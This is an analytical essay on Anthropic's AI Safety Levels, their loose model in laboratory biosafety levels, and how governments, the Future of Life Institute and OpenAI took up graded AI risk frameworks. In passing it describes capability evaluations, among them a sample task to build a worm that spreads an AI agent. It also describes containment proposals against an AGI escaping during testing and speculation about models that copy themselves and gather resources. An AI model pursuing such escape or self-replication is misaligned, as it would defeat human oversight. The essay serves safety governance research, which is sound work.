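# Biosafety level vocabulary as a source of legitimacy for AI safety frameworks

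## Biosafety levels and why their name carries authority

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered grades that Anthropic, an American AI developer, introduced in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic modelled the grades loosely on the biosafety levels (BSLs) that US laboratories use when handling pathogens. Over the next three years, other developers published safety policies with graded risks, and legislators in Europe and some American states began to write such policies into law.

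A company that writes its own safety rules has to persuade other people that the rules deserve respect, and a name from public health may help. It is hard to judge how much the biosafety name helped in this case without separating it from the use of ordered grades for risks or safeguards and from the duty to publish a safety framework. A developer can grade its risks without mentioning biosafety, and a legislature can require a published framework while leaving the grades to the developer.

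Whatever authority Anthropic borrowed, it borrowed from a system that American scientists and officials built between the early 1970s and 1984.

### The four levels

A biosafety level is a grade of laboratory containment that combines work practices, safety equipment and building features. The levels get stricter from BSL-1 to BSL-4. The reference manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes jointly with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

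BSL-1 covers well-characterised agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. A standard example is K-12, a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Biosafety and biohazard considerations of HSV-1–based oncolytic viral immunotherapy*, an article on a cancer treatment that uses modified herpes viruses, lists the BSL-1 controls as standard microbiological practice, protective clothing as needed, a bench, a door and a sink for washing hands.

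BSL-2 laboratories handle agents that make people ill, though usually not seriously. *Enhancing safety with an AI-empowered assessment and monitoring system for BSL-3 facilities* gives *Salmonella* as an example. The laboratory restricts entry and provides medical surveillance for its staff. Any procedure that could cause splashes or a fine mist must be done in a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps the mist away from the worker.

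BSL-3 is for agents that can cause severe or fatal disease, often through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Containment at this level depends heavily on the building. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes rooms that stand apart from other laboratories behind double-door entries. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so any leak flows inwards, and filters catch pathogens before the exhaust leaves. Staff need special training and do their experiments in ventilated cabinets.

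BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus. Staff either work through gloves built into gas-tight cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and they shower before they leave.

Strictly, a biosafety level applies to laboratory work rather than to a microbe, though people often speak of "a BSL-3 virus". The level depends on the microbe's infectivity, the severity of the disease it causes, how easily it spreads, and what the laboratory plans to do with it. A microbe that needs only BSL-2 in ordinary handling can need BSL-3 when a laboratory grows it in high concentrations or on a large scale. This is why the BMBL calls risk assessment of the particular protocol its core principle. It acknowledges that no single document could list every combination of risk and safeguard.

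### From hazard classes to a manual

Laboratory workers have long caught infections from the microbes they study. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 such cases. More than half had occurred in research laboratories, and about 4.4% of all the cases were fatal. In 1974 the CDC had published a classification that sorted microbes already known to doctors into classes by hazard and paired the higher classes with stricter containment.

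Recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, was harder to grade because nobody knew how dangerous a spliced organism would be. Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued its first rules for such work. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) traces the dispute over the technique's risks to 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with a virus that infects *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned him to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

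Two years later, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a newly isolated enzyme made it possible to join DNA from different sources, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The resulting committee, chaired by Berg, called in July 1974 for a voluntary worldwide moratorium on two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

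In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, to find a way to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. The working groups proposed matching each class of experiment to a degree of containment. The group on DNA from higher organisms defined three major levels of hazard, with subclasses, and "arbitrarily", in Fredrickson's word, attached a complicated hierarchy of containment conditions to them. Its members were painfully aware that existing knowledge was inadequate and that the answers would have to come from the experiments they were restricting. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, led a session on another safeguard, biological containment, which meant using carrier viruses and bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory.

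On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one of them suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to unite and settle the matter themselves. The next morning they approved, by an overwhelming show of hands, Brenner's proposition that "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." They disagreed far more about the containment levels. Berg then called a vote on the whole provisional statement, and four or five people, including James Watson, voted against it. The following day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

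The NIH Guidelines of 1976 set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with a parallel scale for weakened host organisms. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the CDC and NIH had established a four-level guidance framework for infectious agents and toxins by 1979. The first edition of the BMBL followed in 1984. Some scientists still use the older labels and call a BSL-3 room a P3 laboratory.

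### Containment and the lawmakers

During the moratorium, the choice was whether to do an experiment. Graded containment let people argue instead about how strict the containment should be. After 1976, a scientist could tell a worried senator that a risky experiment would go ahead only in a P3 or P4 laboratory, and they could then argue about whether P3 was enough.

Fredrickson describes about half a decade of recriminations that followed, with town meetings, lawsuits seeking injunctions, and bills in townships, states and Congress. But Congress never passed a statute on recombinant DNA research, and the NIH stayed in charge of the rules. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, treats this as a tactical success. They write that for many American biomedical scientists, a show of self-regulation was a consistently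 effective way to avoid premature legislation.

The same essay denies that this kind of success amounts to trust. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the Asilomar scientists were making public policy "in private". The NIH answered such criticism by adding a handful of public-interest members to its advisory committee, but the essay doubts that they had much effect. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation may have won the public's acquiescence and protected the autonomy of science for a time, but ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". The defensible claim, which is more modest than the legend of Asilomar, is that containment levels helped scientists keep lawmakers' forbearance through the worst years of the dispute, though they may not have won lawmakers' trust.

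The critics' more serious complaint is that containment crowded out other questions. Jasanoff and colleagues note that the conference excluded biosecurity and ethics from its agenda and did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. It also did not take up the deliberate release of modified organisms, because the participants felt that they could not reliably assess it. All of these issues resurfaced in the fight over genetically modified crops, which led to wrecked test plots, boycotts and a case at the World Trade Organization. The historian Sheldon Krimsky had criticised the narrow agenda decades earlier.

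Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) examines the rise and fall of genetic engineering controls in the United States and Britain. In her book on the same history, Wright argued that Asilomar set the tone for later policy by treating the issues as technical ones, in which biomedical researchers naturally took the lead. She held that scientific uncertainty persisted throughout the period, so the evidence alone cannot explain why the controls were loosened. In her view, the explanation also has to include who wanted them gone, above all elite researchers and the young biotechnology industry.

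By Fredrickson's chronology, however, new evidence arrived before the NIH loosened the Asilomar rules. A 1977 conference at Falmouth concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the NIH did not substantively relax the rules until the end of 1978. This order of events does not rule out pressure from industry as well.

James B. Lewis (2009) defends the narrow agenda, arguing that Asilomar succeeded because its organisers took on only the danger to public health, which had prompted the meeting and which science could in principle resolve. He and the critics agree on what the scientists did but differ over whether it was the scientists' place to decide which questions could wait. Radical biologists had put that objection to the conference in an open letter from the group Science for the People. The group's *Dealing With Experts* later observed that the experts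 disagreed most visibly about whether containment was adequate, while the gravest threat probably lay in the eventual uses of the technique. Choosing a containment level for an organism does not settle whether anyone should make it.

### What binds a laboratory

The levels have less legal force than their reputation might suggest. The BMBL describes itself as "an advisory document" that "is not intended to be a regulatory document", though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. The previous edition offered its recommendations as a voluntary guide or code of practice.

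Funding conditions also give the levels force. Since 1976 the NIH has required institutions that it funds for recombinant DNA work to set up an institutional biosafety committee to oversee the experiments. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Most of these committees also oversee other dangerous biological work, although the NIH does not require it.

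The other instrument is the law on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regards as potentially severe threats to public health or agriculture. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. The programme's regulations require the laboratory to write a biosafety plan and to consider the BMBL when doing so. Even here, the laboratory is bound by the regulations and its own plan, and the manual applies only through them.

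Federal funding conditions and select agent regulations don't cover a private laboratory that takes no federal money and holds no select agents, though workplace safety law and local ordinances may still apply to it.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, spent years studying high-containment laboratories (BSL-3 and BSL-4). Their number began to grow in the 1990s, and the growth accelerated after the anthrax attack of 2001. For *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), GAO asked twelve federal agencies whether they tracked the total number of these laboratories and found that none had that mission. It did establish that the number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the terrorist attacks of 2001 to 15, including at least one still in planning. It could learn much less about laboratories that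 were outside the Select Agent Program and had no federal funding, even about where they were and who owned them.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) also found that no agency was responsible for tracking the expansion or for working out the combined risk. The Scientist quoted its finding that "no single regulatory agency has specific responsibility for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories", and contrasted the United States with Britain, where a new high-containment laboratory needs approval or a licence from a central body. According to Security Magazine, GAO found that there were no national guidelines for designing, building and operating the laboratories, so builders followed local standards. The CDC does offer the BMBL as a reference for new construction, but this is compatible with GAO's finding if "guidelines" means rules that builders must follow.

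In July 2014, days after the CDC halted shipments of high-hazard material because of safety lapses in its own laboratories, GAO issued another report. It found that oversight was fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In later testimony, GAO credited federal departments with some progress, for instance on duplicated oversight, but the government still had not put one body in charge of oversight.

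These findings concern how the levels are overseen, but they also have serious, if indirect, implications for the evidence behind the levels themselves. Showing that BSL-3 controls prevent infections at some rate requires knowing how many infections occur and how many people work in how many laboratories. Pike collected 3,921 cases, but GAO found that for much of the high-containment sector no federal agency knew even the number of laboratories, so nobody could calculate a rate for that sector. The engineering logic of the controls is sound enough, since inward airflow lets fewer germs escape, but there is no measured estimate of how much safety each step up the scale adds. The BMBL relies instead on the judgement of specialists, more than 200 of whom contributed to the sixth edition. Its instruction to assess each protocol separately is a sensible response to limited data.

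### Three kinds of legitimacy

Sociologists of organisations use the concept of legitimacy to describe how a rule can command more respect than its enforcement or evidence would justify. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) traces the most widely used definition to the sociologist Mark Suchman, who described legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. Because legitimacy is a perception, it may not match how well an organisation works.

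*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy, including pragmatic and moral legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A university administrator, for example, may support biosafety committees only because NIH grants depend on having one. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's judgment that the conduct is right. At Asilomar, the lawyer Harold Green praised the scientists' moratorium as a moral precedent for how science should deal with such issues, though he stood to gain nothing from it.

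Cognitive legitimacy differs from the other kinds because it involves hardly any judgement. It comes from being easy to understand and taken for granted. Reinecke and Bommel describe the process as sorting, in which the audience places an organisation in a class it already knows. Newspaper readers do this when they learn that a virus is in a BSL-4 laboratory and ask nothing further.

Deephouse and colleagues add a distinction that matters for any borrowed name. They call an organisation "proper" when someone has actively evaluated and approved it, and "accepted" when people take it for granted without a recent evaluation. In their example, shoppers accept an old food company without thinking, while state inspectors examine it regularly and find it proper. They argue that acceptance is more secure, because an organisation under regular examination can fail the next one, while nobody is testing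 the organisation that people take for granted. They also note that much of the public's acceptance starts with knowing that some authority has checked.

They also recall a 1977 argument by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan that an organisation can gain legitimacy by adopting forms its society already respects, whether or not those forms make it more efficient. The adopted forms protect the organisation from questions about its conduct. A respected name can presumably do the same, at least with people who know the name better than what it refers to.

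### Gaining acceptance by comparison

Corporate reporting on environmental and social performance is a well-documented case of a form borrowed from accounting. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) launched guidelines for it in 1999, when few companies had a settled way of doing it. Its promoters presented the new practice as a counterpart to financial reporting, which large companies already did and investors understood.

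In *The Role of Analogy in the Institutionalization of Sustainability Reporting*, a case study, Etzion and Ferraro (2010) examined the GRI's deliberate efforts to turn sustainability reporting into an established practice and asked what part analogy played at each stage. They concluded that analogy was mainly a normative mechanism in the early stages. By stressing how much the new practice resembled an existing institution, the GRI signalled conformity and gained legitimacy, and companies adopted the practice mostly for instrumental reasons, that is, for what it would do for them. Once the idea had won some initial acceptance, analogy also took on a cognitive function, as a tool for thinking about what the new practice should contain, and began to shape the design of the institution.

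The effort succeeded by the usual measures. *The pre-history of sustainability reporting* describes such reports as standard practice, at least among large companies, and cites the accounting firm KPMG, which in 2011 called corporate responsibility reporting "the de facto law for business". KPMG sells services to companies that report, so it has reason to exaggerate, but the spread of the practice is not in dispute.

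Etzion and Ferraro make a plausible case for how the analogy could have contributed to this success, but they don't measure how much it did. They followed one organisation and had no comparable one that launched the same guidelines without the analogy. Growing pressure on companies from investors and campaigners might have produced sustainability reports anyway.

If the pattern in sustainability reporting is general, the founders of a new regime will insist on its likeness to an established model at the start, when they most need acceptance, and will feel freer to depart from that model later. The case also shows that a new regime can resemble an established one in form before it does in substance. Sustainability reports benefited from the comparison with financial reports even though they were often voluntary, while the law requires listed companies to have their financial reports audited.

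### What the name may suggest

Someone told that a new set of safety rules resembles the biosafety levels may draw up to three conclusions that nobody has stated. The most natural is that the new rules are established, meaning that people other than their authors worked them out and that they have lasted. The biosafety levels clearly are established, since their manual is in its sixth edition and they have been in routine use for four decades.

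A listener may also assume that an outsider checks whether a laboratory claiming level 3 operates at that level. This is a fair assumption about a laboratory registered to hold select agents, but not about a private laboratory without that registration.

Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 also makes the scale look like a measurement, as if somebody had established how much danger each step removes. The scientists who first matched hazards to containment at Asilomar knew they were guessing and said so to one another. Their guesses have held up reasonably well, but a level's number does not show which parts of the scale rest on data and which on the judgement of experienced people.

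## How Anthropic presented AI Safety Levels to governments and the press in 2023

Researchers had proposed graded precautions for AI well before Anthropic did, but few of them drew on biology. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines how developers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work, when the tests might give it a chance to escape. It sorts methods of confinement into light, medium and heavy, according to how much each would burden the developers. An off-button within easy reach adds almost no burden. Restricting the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers would be much safer, but it counts as heavy because it would make the system harder to study and less useful.

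Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, kept the three grades and considered who would accept them. They expected a team in a competitive race to refuse heavy containment because the team would fall behind its rivals. They do not mention biosafety in either paper, although graded "containment" may bring pathogens to mind. They saw malware research as the nearest well-studied parallel and took their tools from computer security, such as virtual machines and computers without a network connection.

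Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, reviewed how other fields handle hazardous research to find ways to limit the misuse of software that generates convincing fake audio, video and text. Their list of biosafety practices includes audits, graded safety levels, and an outside organisation, such as the CDC, that defines the levels. They thought machine learning might adopt both the levels and an organisation to define them. In one version, a person or organisation that passed an audit would gain access to all research material at a given level, which is closer to a security clearance than to a laboratory grade.

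Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that a practice can exist in another field without being widely followed or beneficial there. Their own sketch of biosafety, in which local governments audit laboratories at random times, is more orderly than the oversight GAO investigators found in the United States. There is no sign that Anthropic drew on their paper. They wanted an outside body to define the levels, but Anthropic defined its own.

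### Responsible scaling

The conditional promise in Anthropic's policy came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. The team developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable, for instance by training them with more computing power.

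METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared on 26 September, a week after Anthropic published its policy. It describes a document in which a developer states which abilities its current safeguards can handle and when it would be too dangerous to go on. Under such a policy, the developer should name the test results that would make further scaling unsafe, say whether it is prepared to pause, and let outsiders check that it keeps its commitments. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the developer would need to be confident that users could not get that help and that nobody could steal the model. If it could not ensure the first, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not ensure the second, it would have to stop developing models with that ability until its security improved.

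METR, then called ARC Evals, argued that responsible scaling policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would halt only when tests found a dangerous ability. Graded containment had offered biologists a similar compromise in the 1975 dispute over recombinant DNA, but ARC Evals made its proposal without numbered grades or biosafety levels.

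The team said that it intended these policies as a first step for companies, "rather than designed for policymakers". It added that passage on 26 October, after readers worried that it might seem to be offering company promises in place of regulation. Policymakers still took an interest, and in a footnote the team cites discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary.

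### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its levels, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee (US Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI by when he expected them, and he wanted senators to focus most on those two or three years away. He said Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to learn whether AI models could fill in the difficult steps in making biological weapons, which people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

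He asked for three things: a secure supply chain for chips and trained models, a "testing and auditing regime" for new models, and money for the science of measurement. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the testing. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed or misused. New models, he argued, should have to pass safety tests during development and again before release. He also conceded that the science of testing was much less developed for AI than for cars and aeroplanes.

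Amodei did not mention biosafety levels or any other grades. He said the law should keep a model off the market until it passed tests "according to certain standards", but he did not specify the standards. He listed what the tests should cover, with national security risks first, but did not say which results would count as failure.

### What Anthropic published in September

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The policy covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that involve thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic credits Paul Christiano and ARC Evals for the framework behind the commitments, and says it also wrote them in the spirit of policy proposals then emerging in the UK, the EU and the US.

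Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "are modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards" and linked to Wikipedia's article on biosafety levels. The word "standards" slightly overstates the status of the biosafety levels, which come from an advisory manual.

ASL-1 covers systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. For example, a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and thought other leading models probably belonged there too.

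A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could do using search engines and textbooks, or if it shows a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would secure the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, Anthropic would have world-class experts try to extract dangerous help from it, which it expected to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. It would release the model only if they failed.

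Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model. It initially guessed that ASL-4 models might be the main source of a major national security threat, or might be able to copy themselves and gather resources indefinitely, though people could still stop them. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet apply the safeguards for their level. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it could loosen the restrictions substantially after consulting governments.

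To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice a dangerous model in time. It undertook to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model is tested just before it would trigger the warning, and its effective compute then grows almost fourfold before the next test. That test would still give the warning before the model became dangerous. This works only if Anthropic has estimated the sixfold margin correctly, and it conceded that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do.

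Anthropic could also measure the autonomy route to ASL-3 better than the misuse route. For autonomy it listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a simple worm that spreads a language model agent to badly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic had no comparable scored test for misuse. It was still working out with biosecurity experts which threats to measure, and it stressed that people disagreed about every layer of the problem, including how much extra risk should matter.

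Anthropic acknowledged differences between ASLs and biosafety levels. It noted that the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while ASLs above the current one concern systems nobody had yet built, a situation it called "building the airplane while flying it". It also expected levels beyond ASL-4, although the biosafety scale stops at 4. In a footnote, it explained that "ASL-N", like a biosafety level, refers primarily to a set of safety measures, though it would be convenient to speak of "an ASL-3 model".

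Anthropic was mainly responsible for checking its own compliance. A designated officer would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also called for external audits of the safety measures, but as part of its speculative sketch of ASL-4.

### From Washington to Bletchley

Anthropic's short launch announcement introduces the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by comparing them to biosafety levels (BSLs). Further down, Anthropic assures customers that the policy will not disrupt its products, and likens the policy to the testing that cars and aircraft go through before they are sold. Anthropic also contrasts the ASLs with "the relatively stable BSL system", since its own rules would almost certainly need rapid revision.

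On 1 November the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, with ministers and officials from many countries. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, told them that Anthropic had "loosely modeled" its levels on "the internationally recognized BSL system for handling biological materials". Anthropic had also used the word "loosely" in September, but had then described the standards as the US government's rather than as internationally recognized.

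The new wording is fair, since the World Health Organization publishes its own laboratory biosafety manual, which Ovadya and Whittlestone had cited in 2019. It also suited an audience of foreign governments, which might have found an American model less persuasive. But recognition gives the levels little authority, since a country can recognise them without requiring any laboratory to follow them.

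Amodei also left out the differences between AI and biosafety levels that Anthropic had described in September. He called the policy a first attempt and "almost certainly imperfect", but he did not tell the summit that its higher levels concerned systems nobody had built, or that the biosafety system was far more settled. In the policy, a model can reach ASL-3 through autonomy alone. In the speech, models reach ASL-3 when they become useful for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and the danger of autonomous systems escaping human control first arises at ASL-4. This simpler scale is easier to follow and closer to the biosafety scale, where pathogens become steadily more dangerous, but a minister who relied on the speech would have misunderstood what could trigger Anthropic's safeguards.

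Sustainability reporting suggested that a new framework first stresses its similarities to an established one and later its differences. Anthropic presented both at the same time. Its published documents explained how AI Safety Levels differ from biosafety levels, while it mainly stressed the similarities when speaking to governments.

In November, Amodei could tell officials that current models were at ASL-2, what finding would move a model to a higher level, and what Anthropic had committed to do then. He could not have told senators this in July. He explained that each level has an "if-then structure": if a system shows certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. He said he had devised the ASL system himself and had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months.

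Most of the speech has nothing to do with biosafety. The claim to be at level 2 requires only a scale, and the conditional promise came from ARC Evals. Every commitment in the speech would still stand without the biosafety clause. The clause adds a precedent, an assurance that governments already accept graded precautions against something deadly. That precedent is a source of cognitive legitimacy and may have mattered a good deal to an audience of generalists, but nothing from the summit shows how they took it.

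Amodei's request to governments changed less than his vocabulary. In July he asked senators for a testing and auditing regime. He later called responsible scaling policies a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it, and hoped that governments would build testing and auditing regimes from the best parts of each company's policy. He did not want Anthropic's policy "literally written into laws".

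### The British government's version

The British government had already taken up responsible scaling by then. In September Donelan, as technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October. The same day, the government released its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to inform the discussions at Bletchley. The first of its nine processes is "responsible capability scaling", which the law firm Wiggin summarised as identifying, monitoring and mitigating risks, for instance by assessing them in advance. The government offered the non-binding paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge.

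The British paper's phrase "responsible capability scaling" adds one word to ARC Evals' "responsible scaling". British officials could thus adopt the idea under a name that did not come from biosafety, and Donelan's early interest was also in responsible scaling. Influence ran in both directions, since Anthropic had acknowledged British proposals when it wrote its policy. The paper is good evidence that a published, conditional safety policy appealed to a government in 2023, but much weaker evidence that the biosafety name did.

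The accompanying UK government press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action". This overstated the companies' progress, unless officials had a looser standard in mind than ARC Evals did. A month earlier, ARC Evals had only hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

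### A company's label in a licensing proposal

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, adopted the levels in its own policy proposal. It published *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, and revised it on 6 November. The institute started from the claim that AI was the only powerful technology without meaningful binding safety standards. Its proposed remedy includes a table with four rows, ASL-1 to ASL-4, and notes that the first three capability descriptions follow Anthropic's classification.

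The institute added computing thresholds and public authorities with power over developers. The comparison below leaves out the capability descriptions, which are nearly the same in both schemes up to ASL-3.

| Level | Anthropic, September 2023 | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No measures | No measures |
| ASL-2 | The company follows current good practice and tests for signs of ASL-3 | The developer registers with its national authority; authorities audit the model wherever people can use it |
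| ASL-3 | The company secures the weights before training and releases the model only if expert attackers fail | Applies from 10²⁶ operations; the national authority approves a safety plan before training, and authorities wherever people can use the model approve a numerical limit on its risk before release |
| ASL-4 | Undefined; the company promises a definition before it trains an ASL-3 model | Applies from 10²⁷ operations; an international agency approves the plan and certifies a formal proof of safety |

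In the ASL-3 row, the Future of Life Institute turned Anthropic's label into a proposal for licensing. It took the description of capability almost word for word from Anthropic's launch announcement, including the mention of search engines and textbooks. It added that a model would also qualify if it counted as a "very capable foundation model" under provisions of the EU's AI Act, and it set a threshold of 10²⁶ total operations used in training.

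A developer planning to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would face different requirements under Anthropic's policy and the institute's table. Under Anthropic's policy, the amount of computation does not settle the model's level. The developer tests the model during training, and it stays at ASL-2 unless a test gives a positive result. In that case, the developer checks whether its own safeguards are ready and pauses if they are not. Under the institute's table, if the computing threshold is read as sufficient on its own, the model is ASL-3 before training starts, because the developer already knows how much computation it intends to use. The developer must therefore write a safety plan and wait for its national authority to approve it. To release the model in the United States and Britain, it must then submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised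 level, and authorities in both countries must accept it.

The state now makes the decision, and the developer needs its permission before starting the activity, as with a licence. The developer also has to prove something different. Anthropic asked whether skilled attackers had failed to get dangerous help from the model, whereas the institute asked for a quantitative bound on the risk of major harm, only weeks after Anthropic had written that nobody could truly bound what a generative model can do. A regulator might accept a rough estimate, but one that insisted on a rigorous bound could have kept ASL-3 models off the market for years.

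The label also had consequences for models already on sale. Anthropic had assured customers that its policy would not affect current uses of Claude. But it had classed Claude 2 as ASL-2, and under the institute's table an ASL-2 model needs registration and government audits in every country where it is available.

The two schemes' ASL-4 levels share only a name. Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 system would surpass the best humans in some key areas but not in all areas. The institute reserved the level for systems that could enable AGI, which it defined as AI able to do all economically valuable cognitive tasks at human-expert level. It required developers to prove formally that such a system was controllable, shared human values and had a kill switch that nobody could remove. Its computing threshold for ASL-4 was ten times the one for ASL-3. At Bletchley, Amodei said available computation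 was growing eightfold a year, and at that rate developers would go from one threshold to the other in about thirteen months.

The institute's table shows how easily an organisation that wanted binding rules could reuse a company's numbered levels and replace the company's promises with permits. But the institute cited Anthropic's classification, and did not need the biosafety levels to make its case for licensing.

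### What newspapers reported

No known news report from 2023 explains the levels or their laboratory model, so press accounts offer no evidence that the biosafety comparison helped journalists understand the policy. The available coverage is of the July hearing, which took place before the levels existed, and it focuses on biological weapons. Fox News led with Amodei's warning that AI might be only a few years from enabling biological attacks, and The Washington Times (2023) reported Anthropic's six months of work with biosecurity experts.

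Both outlets presented safety as something Anthropic claimed about itself. Fox News put "safety and research company" in quotation marks, and The Washington Times called Anthropic "the self-styled AI safety and research company". A scale with origins in public health might have been harder to present as just the company's own claim, which would have helped a company seeking trust.

The same coverage also shows how qualifications can disappear between a technical document and a newspaper. In his written testimony, Amodei called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and acknowledged that they might sound like science fiction. The Washington Times reported him as saying that humanity faces an existential risk from AI in the long term, though he may have put it more strongly at the hearing than in writing. Readers who learned about the levels from such reporting could easily have missed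 that they were "loosely" modeled on biosafety levels.

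## Which other developers and researchers took up the levels, 2023 to 2025

By late 2025 at least eleven other developers had followed Anthropic in publishing a frontier safety framework, a company's policy on how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Most of them ranked risks in some way, but none called its grades AI Safety Levels or took their name from biosafety. Researchers adopted Anthropic's levels more readily, and some used them as a scale for the whole field.

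### OpenAI's grades

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of risk. The order of these grades is clear without explanation, but no outside institution backs them. People may associate ASL-3 with a sealed laboratory, while a grade of High reflects only OpenAI's own judgment.

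The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, keeps only two levels, High and Critical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise it in the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The framework covers biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards in place for it. A model is Critical if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. Although the framework covers biological dangers, it does not take the names of its levels from biology.

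According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure software on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a model then in development, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated Astra Critical, the first model the company had given that rating.

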